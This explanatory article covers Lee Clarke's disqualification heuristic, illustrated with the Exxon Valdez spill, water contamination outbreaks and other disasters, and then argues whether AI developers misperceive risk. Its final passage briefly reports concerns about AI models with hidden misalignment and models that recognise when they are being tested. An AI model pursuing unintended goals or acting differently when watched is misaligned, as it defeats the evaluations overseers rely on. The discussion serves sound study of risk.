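# Lee Clarke's disqualification heuristic and how AI developers perceive risk

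## Clarke's concept and the Exxon Valdez oil spill

The disqualification heuristic is a habit of organizations that run dangerous technology. They dismiss information that contradicts their belief in their own safety and give weight to information that supports it, so they misjudge the risk. Lee Clarke, a sociologist at Rutgers University who studied disasters and organizational failure, introduced the term after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. His cases come from oil and nuclear power, but the idea applies to any organization that must judge the danger of its own technology before a disaster happens, including companies that build advanced AI.

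The definition comes from a short report Clarke wrote for the Natural Hazards center at the University of Colorado. *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill* (Clarke 1989) drew on ten days of fieldwork in Alaska that July, about twenty interviews and the official plans for dealing with a spill. The report is dated 1989 and cites a newspaper story from November 29, so the text dates from the last weeks of that year. In 1993 Clarke published an article on the idea, "The Disqualification Heuristic: When Do Organizations Misperceive Risk?", in the fifth volume of the series Research in Social Problems and Public Policy. The 1989 report already contained the definition, the main case and the remedies.

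### From the public's errors to the organization's

A heuristic is a rule of thumb for judging under uncertainty. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman pioneered the study of heuristics, and Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and their co-workers applied it to risk. In the best-known example, the availability heuristic, people who have just heard about an airline crash rate flying as more dangerous for a while because the crash comes easily to mind. Overconfidence is another example. Most drivers think they are unlikely to have an accident because they drive well, although the overall chance of having one is fairly high. Heuristics do harm when they consistently err in the same direction, but Slovic's group found that much of the time they fit the data on risk reasonably well.

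Most of this research was about why ordinary people misjudge risks. According to Beamish's *Environmental Hazard and Institutional Betrayal* (2001), analysts in the 1970s and 1980s used experts' probabilities as the benchmark and tried to explain why the public's judgments differed. But the same literature contained evidence against using that benchmark. Beamish notes that people who work in the nuclear industry are as prone to underestimate its dangers as the wider population is to overestimate them.

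Clarke was not alone in thinking that experts, too, misjudge risk. His contribution was to look for the source of the error in organizations as well as in experts' thinking. His earlier book *Acceptable Risk?* took a similar approach to the 1981 contamination of an office building in Binghamton, New York. According to the summary from its publisher, University of California Press, the book traced decisions about acceptable risk more to relationships among organizations than to the authority of any one person or agency.

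An organization has no mind to take shortcuts with, so Clarke explains in steps how it can have a heuristic. Professionals use rules of thumb like everyone else. When many professionals in one field rely consistently on the same rule for years, it becomes what he calls a paradigm, a set of ideas that people use to organize and interpret uncertain information. His example is the early civilian nuclear industry, where professionals were extremely confident about safety despite sparse objective evidence, and their confidence blunted public debate over studies that cast doubt on it. Finally, the shared idea becomes part of the organization's routines, where it can outlast the people who first held it.

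The disqualification heuristic is one such shared rule. Clarke defines it as "a mechanism that filters out bad information" while highlighting the good. In Alaska, planners focused on twelve years without a major accident and filtered out the possibility of oil along many miles of coastline. Clarke adds that the heuristic narrows the range of possibilities planners consider, so they never examine the most troubling ones thoroughly, and that dissenters are often shut out of the decision as well.

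### The plan and the spill

Oil reaches the port of Valdez through the trans-Alaska pipeline, which opened in 1977, and leaves by tanker through Prince William Sound. Alyeska Pipeline Service Company, which ran the pipeline for seven oil companies, was also mainly responsible for the first response to a spill. At least five official contingency plans applied to the Sound in 1989. Alyeska's plan, the most directly relevant, was 248 pages long, and perhaps two-thirds of those pages were maps and lists of equipment.

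The plan estimated that the most likely spill during the terminal's expected thirty-year life would be 1,000 barrels (a barrel is 42 gallons). It then worked through two larger spills, of 4,000 and 200,000 barrels. State regulators had insisted on including the 200,000-barrel spill over Alyeska's strong objections. Alyeska introduced it by stating that such a spill was "highly unlikely", then gave about two pages of detail.

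Shortly after midnight on March 24, 1989, the Exxon Valdez struck Bligh Reef and spilled about 260,000 barrels of oil (nearly 11 million gallons). Clarke gives figures for both what the plan assumed and what happened.

| | Smaller scenario | Larger scenario | Actual spill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil lost | 4,000 barrels | 200,000 barrels | about 260,000 barrels |
| Wind | 8 knots | 5 knots | calm at first, 70 miles per hour by the third day |
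| Floating barriers (boom) | around the ship within 3 hours | on the scene in 2.5 to 5 hours | around the ship after at least 35 hours |
| Dispersant (chemicals that break up oil) | on the scene in 9 to 17 hours | no time given | 4,000 gallons on hand, nearly 500,000 needed |
| Communication and coordination | flawless | flawless | hours of confusion over who should decide |
| Outcome | 100 barrels never recovered | 10,000 barrels left in the environment | oil on almost 1,100 miles of shoreline within two weeks |

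Both scenarios assume nearly ideal conditions. Seas stay under five feet, visibility is at least two miles, and every agency knows its role and performs it on time. The wind is lighter in the scenario with the larger spill. Under the plan, crews in the smaller scenario recover 94 percent of the oil that reaches the shore. In the larger one, they recover half the oil at sea and another 15 percent from the beaches, while 15 percent evaporates, 15 percent "will naturally disperse" and 5 percent remains in the environment. Clarke writes in a footnote that he cannot distinguish between the last three categories.

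The figure of 1,000 barrels may well have been right for the most likely spill, since small spills far outnumber large ones. But the most likely size is a poor guide to the damage to expect over thirty years, because one spill like that of the Exxon Valdez releases as much oil as 260 spills of 1,000 barrels. Clarke therefore faults Alyeska for treating the low probability of a big spill as if it determined how bad one would be. The spill could also have been much worse. The ship was carrying more than 50 million gallons and lost roughly a fifth of it, yet its owner, Exxon Shipping Company, called the accident "worse than our worst-case scenarios".

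The response went wrong from the first hours. An official from the state regulator, the Alaska Department of Environmental Conservation, boarded the tanker and woke Alyeska's president by radio-telephone. The president allegedly found the alarm unbelievable and went back to sleep. The only barge that could carry boom to the ship was awaiting replacement, and its 7,000 feet of boom had been unloaded. Reloading it took ten hours. Alyeska's full emergency crew took at least fourteen hours to arrive.

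People in Alaska disagreed about whether a faster response would have worked. Some pointed out that the water stayed "as calm as glass" for the first two days, and blamed organizations in which nobody would make an important decision on their own initiative. Clarke doubts that willpower would have made much difference. The dispersant on hand was less than one percent of what was needed, and he thinks the spreading slick was too large for any amount of boom to contain. The calm water strengthens his case against the plan. For two days the weather was about as favorable as the scenarios had assumed, and the response still failed, so the storm that followed does not explain the failure.

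### The filter at work

There was plenty of evidence of the risk for a filter to screen out. The shipping industry loses hundreds of ships a year, though few of them are supertankers, and at least one spill of more than 7.5 million gallons could be expected somewhere in the world each year. Insurers set premiums partly by working out scenarios of groundings and spills. Several major tanker spills had occurred in Alaska within the previous decade, and an earthquake had destroyed the town of Valdez in 1964. Before the pipeline was built, oil officials themselves had told Congress that "accidents are bound to happen", at the port as well as along the line.

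Clarke suggests that the twelve years without a catastrophic spill since 1977 may have induced a false sense of security. Such a record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose, for illustration, that a catastrophic spill in the Sound had a one-in-twenty chance of happening in any given year. The chance of avoiding one for twelve years would be 0.95 to the twelfth power, or 54 percent, so a clean record would be more likely than not even though the danger was serious. Over the terminal's expected thirty years, the chance of at least one such spill would be 1 minus 0.95 to the thirtieth power, or 79 percent. Clarke makes a similar point, that the risk on any single voyage was low but the risk over the whole course of Alaskan oil development was fairly high.

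The confidence weakened both preparation and oversight. Alyeska once had a team dedicated to preparing for and responding to spills, but in the early 1980s it gave the team's members other primary duties. The Coast Guard reduced its Valdez station's ability to monitor vessels in the approaches to the port. The state regulator approved Alyeska's plan, and its commissioner, Dennis Kelso, later admitted that regulators "placed too much trust in industry". Vice-Admiral Clyde Robbins of the Coast Guard, who later coordinated the federal side of the cleanup, reacted to news of the grounding with "That's impossible. We have the perfect system."

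Clarke infers the filter mostly from its results (a thin plan, a weakened team and an astonished admiral), which limits what the case can prove. The remark about the perfect system came after the accident, so it shows surprise more than how anyone had weighed a warning beforehand. A skeptic could also say that the people in charge had considered a big spill, judged it rare and declined to pay for protection against it. Alyeska's plan did call a large spill unlikely, which is weaker than saying that major spills were impossible, the belief Clarke regards as the heuristic's most important expression. But the way the large-spill scenario entered the plan supports his reading. Alyeska resisted including it, and when regulators forced it to, the plan assumed fair weather and perfect teamwork, which made the scenario much less alarming. A company that had coolly accepted the risk would have had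 less reason to pretend that the cleanup would go well.

### How the belief became procedure

Clarke lists three barriers to what he calls organizational foresight. The first is professional heuristics, which include the disqualification heuristic. The second, over-organization, explains why the belief was so hard to dislodge. Organizations exist in large part to simplify decisions. They do this by setting up routines, which then determine what information gets attention. Clarke writes that in Alaska it became standard operating procedure "to presume the risk innocent until proven dangerous". From then on, an employee could perpetuate the assumption of safety without believing it or thinking about it, just by following the plan, filling the posts on the staffing chart and sending documents for approval in the usual way.

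The response was just as inflexible. Exxon and Alyeska were well prepared for Arctic exploration, oil management and political influence, which they did all the time, but not for protecting Sawmill Bay, the site of one of the Sound's most important salmon hatcheries. In Alyeska's smaller scenario, boom would protect the bay within six hours. After the real spill, no major organization moved to protect it or any other hatchery for several days. Fishers from the town of Cordova and other villages asked Exxon for boom, then the state regulator, without success. They pooled their money, bought boom from as far away as Japan and Europe, and saved the bay themselves.

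Many Alaskans explained the lack of preparation more simply, saying that realistic planning is expensive and Alyeska wanted to keep its costs down. Clarke grants that avarice is "no trivial motivation in Alaska" but finds this explanation insufficient, because the complacency extended well beyond the companies. The Coast Guard cut back its monitoring even though it had no profits to protect, and the regulator that was supposed to check the industry approved the plan. "Complacent" was one of the words Clarke heard most often in his interviews, and he concludes that it described every party with any influence over the planning.

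The argument works against corporate greed as the full explanation, but less well against financial motives in general. Clarke reports that 85 percent of the state government's budget came from oil, which gave state regulators their own reason not to scrutinize tankers too closely. Financial motives are also compatible with the heuristic, since people with an interest in cheap operation may welcome reassuring information and sincerely find it convincing. The two explanations are therefore difficult to separate on the evidence from Alaska, at least for the state. The Coast Guard is a better case for Clarke because it is a federal service.

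### Shutting out the critics

Information about danger usually reaches an organization through people, so one way to disqualify the information is to exclude those people. Clarke's starkest example is the 1977 licensing hearings on the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Environmental groups critical of the plant got permission for only one expert witness, while 55 experts testified in its support. Two years later, one of the plant's reactors partly melted down. The imbalance shows that the people making the decision had arranged to hear far more expert testimony for the plant than against it, though not that the critics were right or that their witness would have foreseen that particular accident.

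In Alaska, dissent changed the pipeline's design. The original proposal was to bury the whole line. Outside protesters argued that burial would threaten the permafrost and so weaken the pipeline's main support, and forced the industry to reconsider. By 1989, Clarke noticed, Alyeska's official tour of the terminal gave visitors the impression that the industry had buried only half the line because of its own foresight.

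No comparable fight took place over the tankers. The public focused on the benefits of oil, and debate about its dangers focused on the pipeline, as if it posed the only risks. The companies and agencies took the lack of significant opposition as agreement. Clarke calls this a spurious consensus, his third barrier. It means that fewer outsiders press unwelcome information on an organization, and its managers can read the silence as further evidence that the system is sound.

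### Clarke's remedies

Clarke thinks the habit is common but not universal, since air safety inspectors welcome even inaccurate accident reports. His remedies, addressed to the officials then planning to move radioactive waste to Yucca Mountain in Nevada, start with realistic worst-case scenarios. He wants planners to introduce some adverse conditions and see what fails, as planners in the nuclear industry do when they assume confusion among the organizations responding to a reactor accident. He does not ask them to imagine the worst thing possible, which in Prince William Sound would be complete immobilization and would leave nothing to plan. Alyeska could have started by adding a gale, a missing barge and a regulator who cannot reach anyone by telephone to its large scenario.

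He also wants planners to study real failures, because these include details that would seem absurd in an invented scenario. Workers at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama were following standard procedure when they tested for air leaks near the reactor with lit candles. Clarke concedes that such exercises guarantee nothing, but he thinks they give planners a chance to question the assumption that any failure will be minor.

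Clarke's other main remedy is outside criticism. He argues that decision makers should seek advice from people with no direct relationship to their organization, including people who may have an interest in seeing its mission fail. He acknowledges that managers will find this unattractive, but answers that inviting such criticism is no more perilous than the technical problems the organization already handles. He also doubts that real scrutiny will come from within the organization that bears the main responsibility. He recommends using a wider range of heuristics in decision making and warns against agreeing too early. He expects these measures to partly offset the limits of formal organization, but not to overcome them.

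Alyeska's plan shows how easily an organization can follow such advice in form only. Its outside regulator demanded a large-spill scenario, Alyeska supplied one that assumed a wind of only five knots, and the regulator approved it. Clarke later called such plans "fantasy documents."

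## How to tell disqualification from other ways of missing a warning

### Plans as evidence of safety

A fantasy document is a plan in which an organization claims it can control a disaster, though it has neither the experience nor the means to do so. Clarke and the sociologist Charles Perrow applied the idea in a 1996 article to the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island, which never went into commercial operation, and Clarke wrote a book about such plans, *Mission Improbable*, in 1999. To run Shoreham, the Long Island Lighting Company needed a plan for evacuating the people around it. Suffolk County decided that no plan would work and refused to take part, so the company wrote one that relied on its own employees. An evacuation would have meant moving hundreds of thousands of people. Guillén (2001) notes in a review of the book that nobody can assume emergency workers will stay at their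 posts while their own families are in danger.

Planners base such documents on disasters they know. Electric utilities deal with storms all the time, so they adapted their storm plans to reactor accidents, which are rare and much harder to control. This makes an unmeasurable uncertainty look like a manageable risk. Guillén's favorite example is the US Postal Service's plan for nuclear war, which covered the chain of command and the available transport. In the early 1980s members of Congress asked who would be left to write or read letters.

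People with false confidence can produce a fantasy document, because a thin plan looks adequate to those who do not expect to need it. But organizations also write these plans to reassure regulators, courts and the public. Clarke thinks they do so even when almost everyone involved can see that real planning is impossible. A fantasy document is therefore weak evidence that its writers believe it.

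An approved plan can sustain an organization's confidence because it looks like proof that the organization can cope, although the organization would have produced one whether or not it could. Guillén finds Clarke undecided about how much this matters. In parts of the book, Clarke treats the plans as having little effect on daily work, but later he blames them for lower vigilance and missed chances to learn. Guillén suspects that the later view is right. Alyeska's decision to give its spill team other duties is consistent with that view, but does not show that the plan was the reason.

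### Similar failures with different causes

People ignore warnings before many disasters, for different reasons. Choo (2008), in *Organizational disasters*, sorts the information problems involved into blind spots, denial of risk and obstacles in an organization's structure. Disqualification is closest to denial, but it also resembles several better-known ideas.

Confirmation bias is the closest equivalent to disqualification in individuals. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), an article on the safety of particle colliders, cites the psychologist Leon Festinger's view that people seek information consistent with their beliefs and avoid information that is not. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) distinguishes this from conservatism bias, which means revising a belief too little after new evidence arrives. Disqualification includes both errors, but it is harder to correct because it operates through shared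 routines. Johnson's *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) describes how the physicist Robert Oppenheimer gave theoretical reasons why uranium atoms could not split, then changed his mind when a colleague showed him the signals on a laboratory oscilloscope. By contrast, changing one admiral's mind in Valdez would not have rewritten Alyeska's plan or rebuilt its spill team.

The British sociologist Barry Turner used the phrase "failure of foresight" for a slower process. According to *Barry Turner*, a retrospective on his work, he held that disasters have an incubation period in which events at odds with accepted beliefs build up while people fail to notice or understand them. One of his cases was the disaster at the Welsh mining village of Aberfan. McLean (2009) recounts in *Lessons from the Aberfan disaster and its aftermath* that on October 21, 1966, a heap of coal waste 500 feet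 above the village began to slide toward its schools. It killed 144 people, 116 of them children. The organizations responsible for the mine knew that mining was dangerous but shared a belief that the waste heaps were not.

Turner's explanation overlaps with Clarke's, because Turner's reasons why warnings go unheeded include rigid beliefs, disregard for complaints from outsiders and reluctance to fear the worst. Disqualification is therefore better understood as one way a disaster can incubate than as a rival theory. An organization can disqualify a warning only after taking it in, which helps distinguish disqualification from other failures. If the relevant facts lie in different offices and nobody connects them, the organization does not yet have a warning to disqualify.

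In the normalization of deviance, people recognize an anomaly but come to accept it. Diane Vaughan, a sociologist at Columbia University, developed the idea from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. From 1981 on, engineers saw that hot gas was damaging rubber seals in the booster rockets, damage the design did not allow for. They studied it, judged that it left enough margin and kept flying. Each safe return made the damage seem more normal. The planners in Alaska did not relax a limit in this way, because they had never seriously considered a large spill in bad conditions. The two processes can reinforce each other, since people may later cite a run of flights with an accepted defect as evidence that the system is safe.

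Concealment differs from disqualification because a person who hides a bad test result understands what it means. In 2000, contaminated water in Walkerton, Ontario, made 2,300 people ill and killed seven. MacGillivray (2014), in *Fast and frugal crisis management*, lists the senior operator's attempts at a cover-up among the failures that made the outbreak worse.

Managers may also see a danger clearly and accept it. Johnson's example is Arthur Compton, who approved the first nuclear reactor experiment in the middle of Chicago, knowing that a runaway reaction would be a disaster. Compton chose not to tell the university's president, who he thought would have had to refuse. Johnson also quotes Perrow's observation that catastrophes are so rare that any one group of managers faces little risk, even when the risk to society is substantial. Such managers can endanger the public even if they judge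 the odds correctly.

### A test for disqualification

Clarke's definition and cases suggest three conditions for recognizing the heuristic. He did not set out a procedure himself, so the wording here is a reconstruction.

1. The organization holds a settled belief that its operation is safe.
2. It receives disconfirming evidence, which is information that makes the belief less likely to be true.
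3. It discounts that evidence because of what it implies, when the quality of the evidence does not justify doing so.

The last condition is the hardest to establish because it concerns people's reasons. The best outward sign is that managers accept reassuring information of a quality they would reject in a warning. Other causes of a missed warning tend to produce different signs.

| Explanation | What an investigator would expect to find |
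|---|---|
| Confirmation bias | One decision maker looks only for support while colleagues weigh the evidence fairly |
| Failure of foresight | Parts of the warning lie in different offices and nobody has put them together |
| Normalization of deviance | Engineers report the anomaly and formally accept it |
| Concealment | Private documents admit a danger that public statements deny |
| Knowing gamble | Managers estimate the danger and decide that the benefit is worth it |
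| Disqualification | Managers answer a warning with objections they do not raise against good news |

MacGillivray's study of water contamination contains two cases that come close to disqualification. In 2001 the parasite cryptosporidium got through the treatment plant in North Battleford, Saskatchewan, and infected at least 5,800 people. Months earlier, the plant had been running without adequate mixing in the unit that settles solids out of the water, and two operators raised concerns. The supervisor replied that the cloudiness and chlorine readings were normal. But cryptosporidium resists chlorine and can be present in clear water, so normal readings were poor evidence that the plant was keeping it out. When an operator objected again just before the outbreak, the earlier "trouble free" period was used as a reason to dismiss the concern.

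North Battleford meets the first two conditions, but the third is less certain. MacGillivray thinks the supervisor was following a general rule of trusting measurements over arguments. If so, the supervisor might have been just as dismissive of a reassuring argument that contradicted a bad reading.

In Sydney, some measurements showed contamination and others did not, and the chairman of the water utility judged the first kind more strictly. In July 1998 tests found parasites in parts of the city's water supply, and the utility had to decide how many customers to warn. Operations staff favored a broad warning because one test had found contamination in a tank at the plant that served most of the city. The chairman set that result aside because the tank was offline, and relied on clear readings just downstream. A senior member of the operations staff pointed out that the utility had recently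 obtained clear readings in areas that later proved to be contaminated. The chairman replied, "I don't want to know about your theory," and the warning stayed narrow.

This is a clear example of the double standard, but it does not settle whether the chairman believed his own argument. The public inquiry concluded that the company's reputation and commercial interests seemed to have influenced him. MacGillivray therefore suggests that the chairman used the rule about facts to justify a decision he had made for other reasons.

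The March 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people, is a weaker example of disqualification than it first appears. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins reports in Risk & Regulation's *Special Issue on Close Calls, Near Misses and Early Warnings* (2010) that the tower involved had released vapor clouds at or near ground level six times in the previous ten years. BP investigated each release without questioning the basic design. The refinery's injury rate was low, which Hopkins thinks would have given the chief executive unwarranted confidence. Most workplace injuries come from slips, trips and falls, so the rate was a poor measure of explosion risk.

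Hopkins puts much of the blame on other causes, although this sounds like Clarke's filter. Managers' pay depended on financial results and injury statistics, the safety experts had no authority over the site, and BP was unwilling to spend what a serious response would have cost. These obstacles could have kept managers from acting on a warning even if they had all believed it. Disqualification is clearest at the top, where people around the chief executive thought he did not want bad news about safety and never told him what the cost cutting had done to the site.

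### How much a warning should count

The value of a piece of evidence depends on how much more likely that evidence is if the system is unsafe than if it is safe. An organization can badly overrate a quiet record, as some invented numbers show. If the yearly risk of a major spill is 5 percent, the chance of twelve years without one is 54 percent, and if the risk is 1 percent, the chance is 89 percent. The quiet record therefore favors the lower risk by about 1.6 to 1. Someone who began by thinking the two risks equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of only 62 percent.

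Suppose managers think there is a 1 percent chance that their system is unsafe, which is odds of 1 to 99. They then receive three independent warnings, each three times as likely to occur if the system is unsafe as if it is safe. Each warning triples the odds, so all three raise them to 27 to 99, which is a probability of 27/126, or about 21 percent.

Managers who consider the warnings one at a time can miss their combined effect. The first warning raises their suspicion from 1 percent to about 3 percent, which still seems negligible, so they dismiss it and go back to 1 percent. They do the same with the next two. No single dismissal looks unreasonable, but the managers end up at 1 percent when they should be at 21 percent.

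With the same numbers, if "unsafe" means a 5 percent yearly chance of a spill and "safe" means 1 percent, it takes about 27 years without a spill to cancel out one such warning. An organization that finds twelve quiet years convincing but dismisses three warnings as noise is giving more weight to the weaker evidence.

Managers who weigh all three warnings and reach a 21 percent suspicion that the system is unsafe can still think it is probably safe without having disqualified anything. If all three warnings come from the same faulty gauge, they are worth no more than one.

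### The problem of hindsight

Ignored warnings look decisive after an accident. Turner studied 85 disasters, and John Downer writes in Risk & Regulation that unheeded warnings invariably came before them. Judging a warning's value also requires knowing how often similar warnings arise in systems that never fail. Perrow, quoted in *Barry Turner*, observed that accident investigations leave those systems out. If such warnings were just as common in safe plants, finding them before all 85 disasters would not show that they help predict accidents. Turner cautioned against judging decision makers "too harshly" in hindsight.

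Comparing how managers treated good and bad news at the same moment, before anyone knew the outcome, gives some protection against this bias. The comparison also works when no disaster follows, as in Sydney. Nobody there is known to have fallen ill, possibly because the parasites were not of an infectious type, so the outcome does not make the warnings look stronger than they were. The chairman's double standard is still visible. The protection is incomplete because the account of the meeting comes from a public inquiry whose witnesses had reputations to defend.

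### When filtering is reasonable

No organization can investigate everything. Turner argued that organizations achieve even minimal coordination by getting their decision makers to "neglect the same kinds of consideration." Clarke agrees that an infinitely flexible organization would be ineffective from day to day. Because every organization filters information, filtering alone is not enough to show disqualification.

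MacGillivray goes further and treats rules of thumb as potentially good tools, especially when information is scarce. At Walkerton, health officials at first assumed that food had caused the outbreak, which was sensible because food was by far the most common source of such symptoms. As evidence began to point to the water, they changed their minds and advised residents to boil it, two days before tests confirmed the contamination. The medical health officer in North Battleford also began with a shortcut based on past outbreaks, but continued to suspect a virus while confirmed cases of cryptosporidium accumulated.

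Repeated false alarms make the judgment harder. Contamination is rare, so most alarms in a water system will be false even when the equipment works properly. After a run of false alarms, staff may conclude that the equipment is broken. Operators at two sites in Scotland ignored genuine low-chlorine alarms for this reason. They had grounds for doubting the alarms, and nothing in MacGillivray's account suggests they doubted them because the implication was unwelcome, so their mistake does not meet the third condition.

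Doubts about a messenger's motives are also legitimate up to a point. Before the North Battleford outbreak, an operator named Peter Allen warned management about cryptosporidium. Management dismissed him largely because he raised the danger only during negotiations over labor issues and working conditions. His motive was a reason to check the claim, which the plant could have done by testing its source water for the parasite. Because management rejected the warning without checking it, its accuracy played no part in the decision.

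According to MacGillivray, the rule that facts outrank speculation works poorly when it is uncertain which evidence is strongest, when the best evidence is only slightly better than the rest, or when the ranking changes with circumstances. He thinks all three are roughly true of water supply. An unnecessary warning also usually does less harm than an outbreak. He suggests that managers act on the strongest evidence but also assign resources to investigate the worst case. An organization that does this can filter evidence heavily without dismissing the worst case.

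### Organizations that look for bad news

Clarke took his counterexample, the air safety inspectors, from research by Michal Tamuz. The inspectors value even an inaccurate report because it can expose a possible failure nobody had anticipated. *Interrogating the Unknown* (Macrae, 2007) studies how people in airline safety oversight identify and interpret weak signals of new risks. Vaughan also has a counterexample from aviation. Her biography in *System Effects, Failure, and Repair* (Vaughan, 2023) describes her book on air traffic control as her "negative case", a study of a system that mostly gets it right.

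Research on high-reliability organizations generalizes from such examples. CBS News' *Sense and Reliability*, a summary of the idea for managers, names nuclear power plants, emergency rooms and firefighting units as organizations that have surprisingly few accidents because they detect and act on weak signals of danger. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists methods that include continuous training, learning from near misses and simulating failures. If these methods work as well as their advocates believe, disqualification can be corrected.

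Perrow was less hopeful, arguing that small failures in complex, tightly linked systems can combine in ways nobody foresees, so some accidents are inevitable however good the management. The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two positions using the history of American nuclear weapons, and found a series of close calls that he thought fitted Perrow's theory better. Clarke sided with the skeptics in 1993. *High reliability organizations* leaves open whether the ideal is "more chimera than reality."

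Clarke says that the disqualification heuristic significantly shaped the history of the US nuclear power industry, but he also praises the industry's operators for rehearsing emergencies in simulators. An industry can evidently improve, so a finding of disqualification should apply to a particular belief at a particular time.

Clarke's doubts about high reliability come from his account of how organizations learn. Organizations do routine things well because they do them often, but catastrophes are too rare to provide that practice. He calls the result "a structurally induced ignorance." Aviation has regular minor incidents to learn from, but an oil terminal that might see one catastrophic spill in several decades does not, so its staff could sincerely want bad news and still receive very little.

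## The argument that AI developers misperceive risk in this way

No published work appears to apply Clarke's term to AI developers, meaning companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The argument that these companies share the habit is therefore an inference from related research. The two closest papers, both from 2026, draw lessons for AI from past disasters but don't cite Clarke.

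### What past disasters suggest about AI

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) apply Vaughan's idea that organizations gradually come to accept departures from a safety standard. They name four conditions that encourage this: production pressure, false assurance from past success, structures that keep information from the people who need it, and weak outside oversight. Before the Challenger launch, schedule pressure reversed the burden of proof, so engineers could stop the launch only by showing that the shuttle was unsafe. At Three Mile Island, operators handled minor faults informally, and what they knew never reached anyone with the authority to act on it. Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, Boeing's own employees did much of the safety analysis that the aviation regulator nominally oversaw.

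Barkett and colleagues argue that all four conditions are present at AI developers. The companies are in a race with one another, as is the United States with China. They count good test scores and uneventful releases as evidence of safety. Their safety teams work separately from the executives who decide on releases, and the companies themselves write and enforce the policies meant to restrain them.

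*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) puts poor risk perception first among six lessons that the AI industry has not learned from earlier disasters. Its AI example is a model that selected patients for extra medical care and used past spending as a measure of illness. In the United States, less money is spent on Black patients for the same conditions, so the model underestimated how ill they were. Its developers had been explicitly worried about bias and still missed the problem. They failed to perceive the risk, but nobody in the example dismissed a warning.

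Their account of Silicon Valley Bank is closer to disqualification. The bank's risk department ran a stress test, found that the bank's bonds were vulnerable to a rise in interest rates, and responded by changing the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, losses on bond sales set off the run that destroyed the bank. If the staff would have left the assumptions alone after a reassuring result, they were applying the double standard that marks disqualification.

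Kroll and colleagues give the argument only partial support, because they reject questions about risk "from AI" that treat AI as a disaster in itself. They think talk of human extinction distracts from the harm AI systems do in actual use. They would fault a company for treating good test scores as proof of safety, but presumably not for playing down extinction.

Neither paper measures anything inside an AI developer. Barkett and colleagues chose their disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they acknowledge that such cases cannot show how often the same conditions end in failure. They write that "consistency is not proof." Resignations by safety researchers and repeated revisions of safety policies could mean that a company is drifting toward danger, or that it is learning. Barkett and colleagues propose checking whether a company revises its policies after new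 safety findings, which would suggest learning, or after moves by its competitors, which would suggest drift, but they leave that comparison to future research.

### The argument step by step

Clarke's account and these papers together suggest the following argument.

1. AI developers believe that their safeguards are good enough.
2. Evidence against that belief reaches them.
3. Commercial and competitive pressure rewards them for discounting it.
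4. They therefore underestimate the danger.

Unwelcome evidence almost certainly reaches the companies, since they publish some of it. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was "becoming increasingly difficult" to rule out that its Claude models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that ruling this out took more subjective judgment than it would like. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" critical hacking abilities in a forthcoming model. But these announcements also count against the argument, because a company that publishes a warning has not simply filtered it out.

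AI developers also face real competitive pressure. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that the Pentagon cut its use of Claude and declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let its models run autonomous weapons or help with surveillance inside the United States. Within hours, OpenAI had announced an agreement to supply models for classified networks. The dispute shows that a company can lose business by holding to a limit while a competitor gains. It does not show anyone discounting evidence of danger, because the disagreement was over how a customer could use the models.

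Collman, Rogero and Brewer describe a more direct incentive in their 2025 critique, *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. They expect that an honest estimate of the total risk would discourage investors and lead policymakers to ask whether the companies should exist at all. The critique appeared in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, but it represents only the three writers' views.

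Such pressure could distort the evidence without anyone lying. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) compares a company that writes one for its own model to a defense lawyer, whose job is to make the strongest case for the client. The company might test the model's hacking ability on tasks unlikely to reveal it, then take the poor performance as reassurance. As a remedy, the paper proposes systematically searching for "defeaters", information that challenges any part of the argument.

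Even strong pressure on developers does not show that they underestimate the danger. They may resist the pressure, or they may judge the danger correctly and go ahead anyway. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could become less safe. A company that acts on this reasoning is knowingly taking a risk, as Compton did with his reactor in Chicago, and could be estimating that risk accurately. Showing that developers misperceive risk requires evidence that they gave particular warnings too little weight.

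### Developers who warn about their own product

The strongest objection is that leading figures at AI companies say publicly that their technology could kill everyone, whereas Alyeska called a large spill highly unlikely. According to *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to*, the chief executives of three top companies have agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority." Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he wondered early on whether to work in the field at all.

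Employees have gone further. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, which is research on making AI systems act as their developers intend. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026), he personally estimates the risk of extinction within a decade at above 10 percent. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Barkett and colleagues concede that people in AI safety are much more aware of the risks than NASA or Boeing were at a comparable stage.

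These statements show that the people who made them do not think AI is safe. They are weaker evidence against the narrower claim that each company believes its own tests and safeguards are adequate. Hubinger also judged current models to be low-risk. His two judgments are consistent, since today's models could be harmless and later ones deadly, but they show that a person can be alarmed about the technology and still be confident about the present product. Similarly, oil officials in Alaska had predicted accidents, yet Alyeska planned for calm seas.

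The companies do express the narrower belief. OpenAI has said that it "sufficiently minimized" the risks of its models, according to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a skeptical review of such statements. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, sets out its case as numbered claims. One is "Threat modeling is sufficient." Another is that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment (pursuing goals their developers did not intend) that the company does not know about. Part of the support for that claim is experience with earlier Anthropic models, which resembles the way a record without serious incidents reassured people in Valdez. But this is only one of four lines of support, and the report lists ways its conclusions could be wrong. For example, models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

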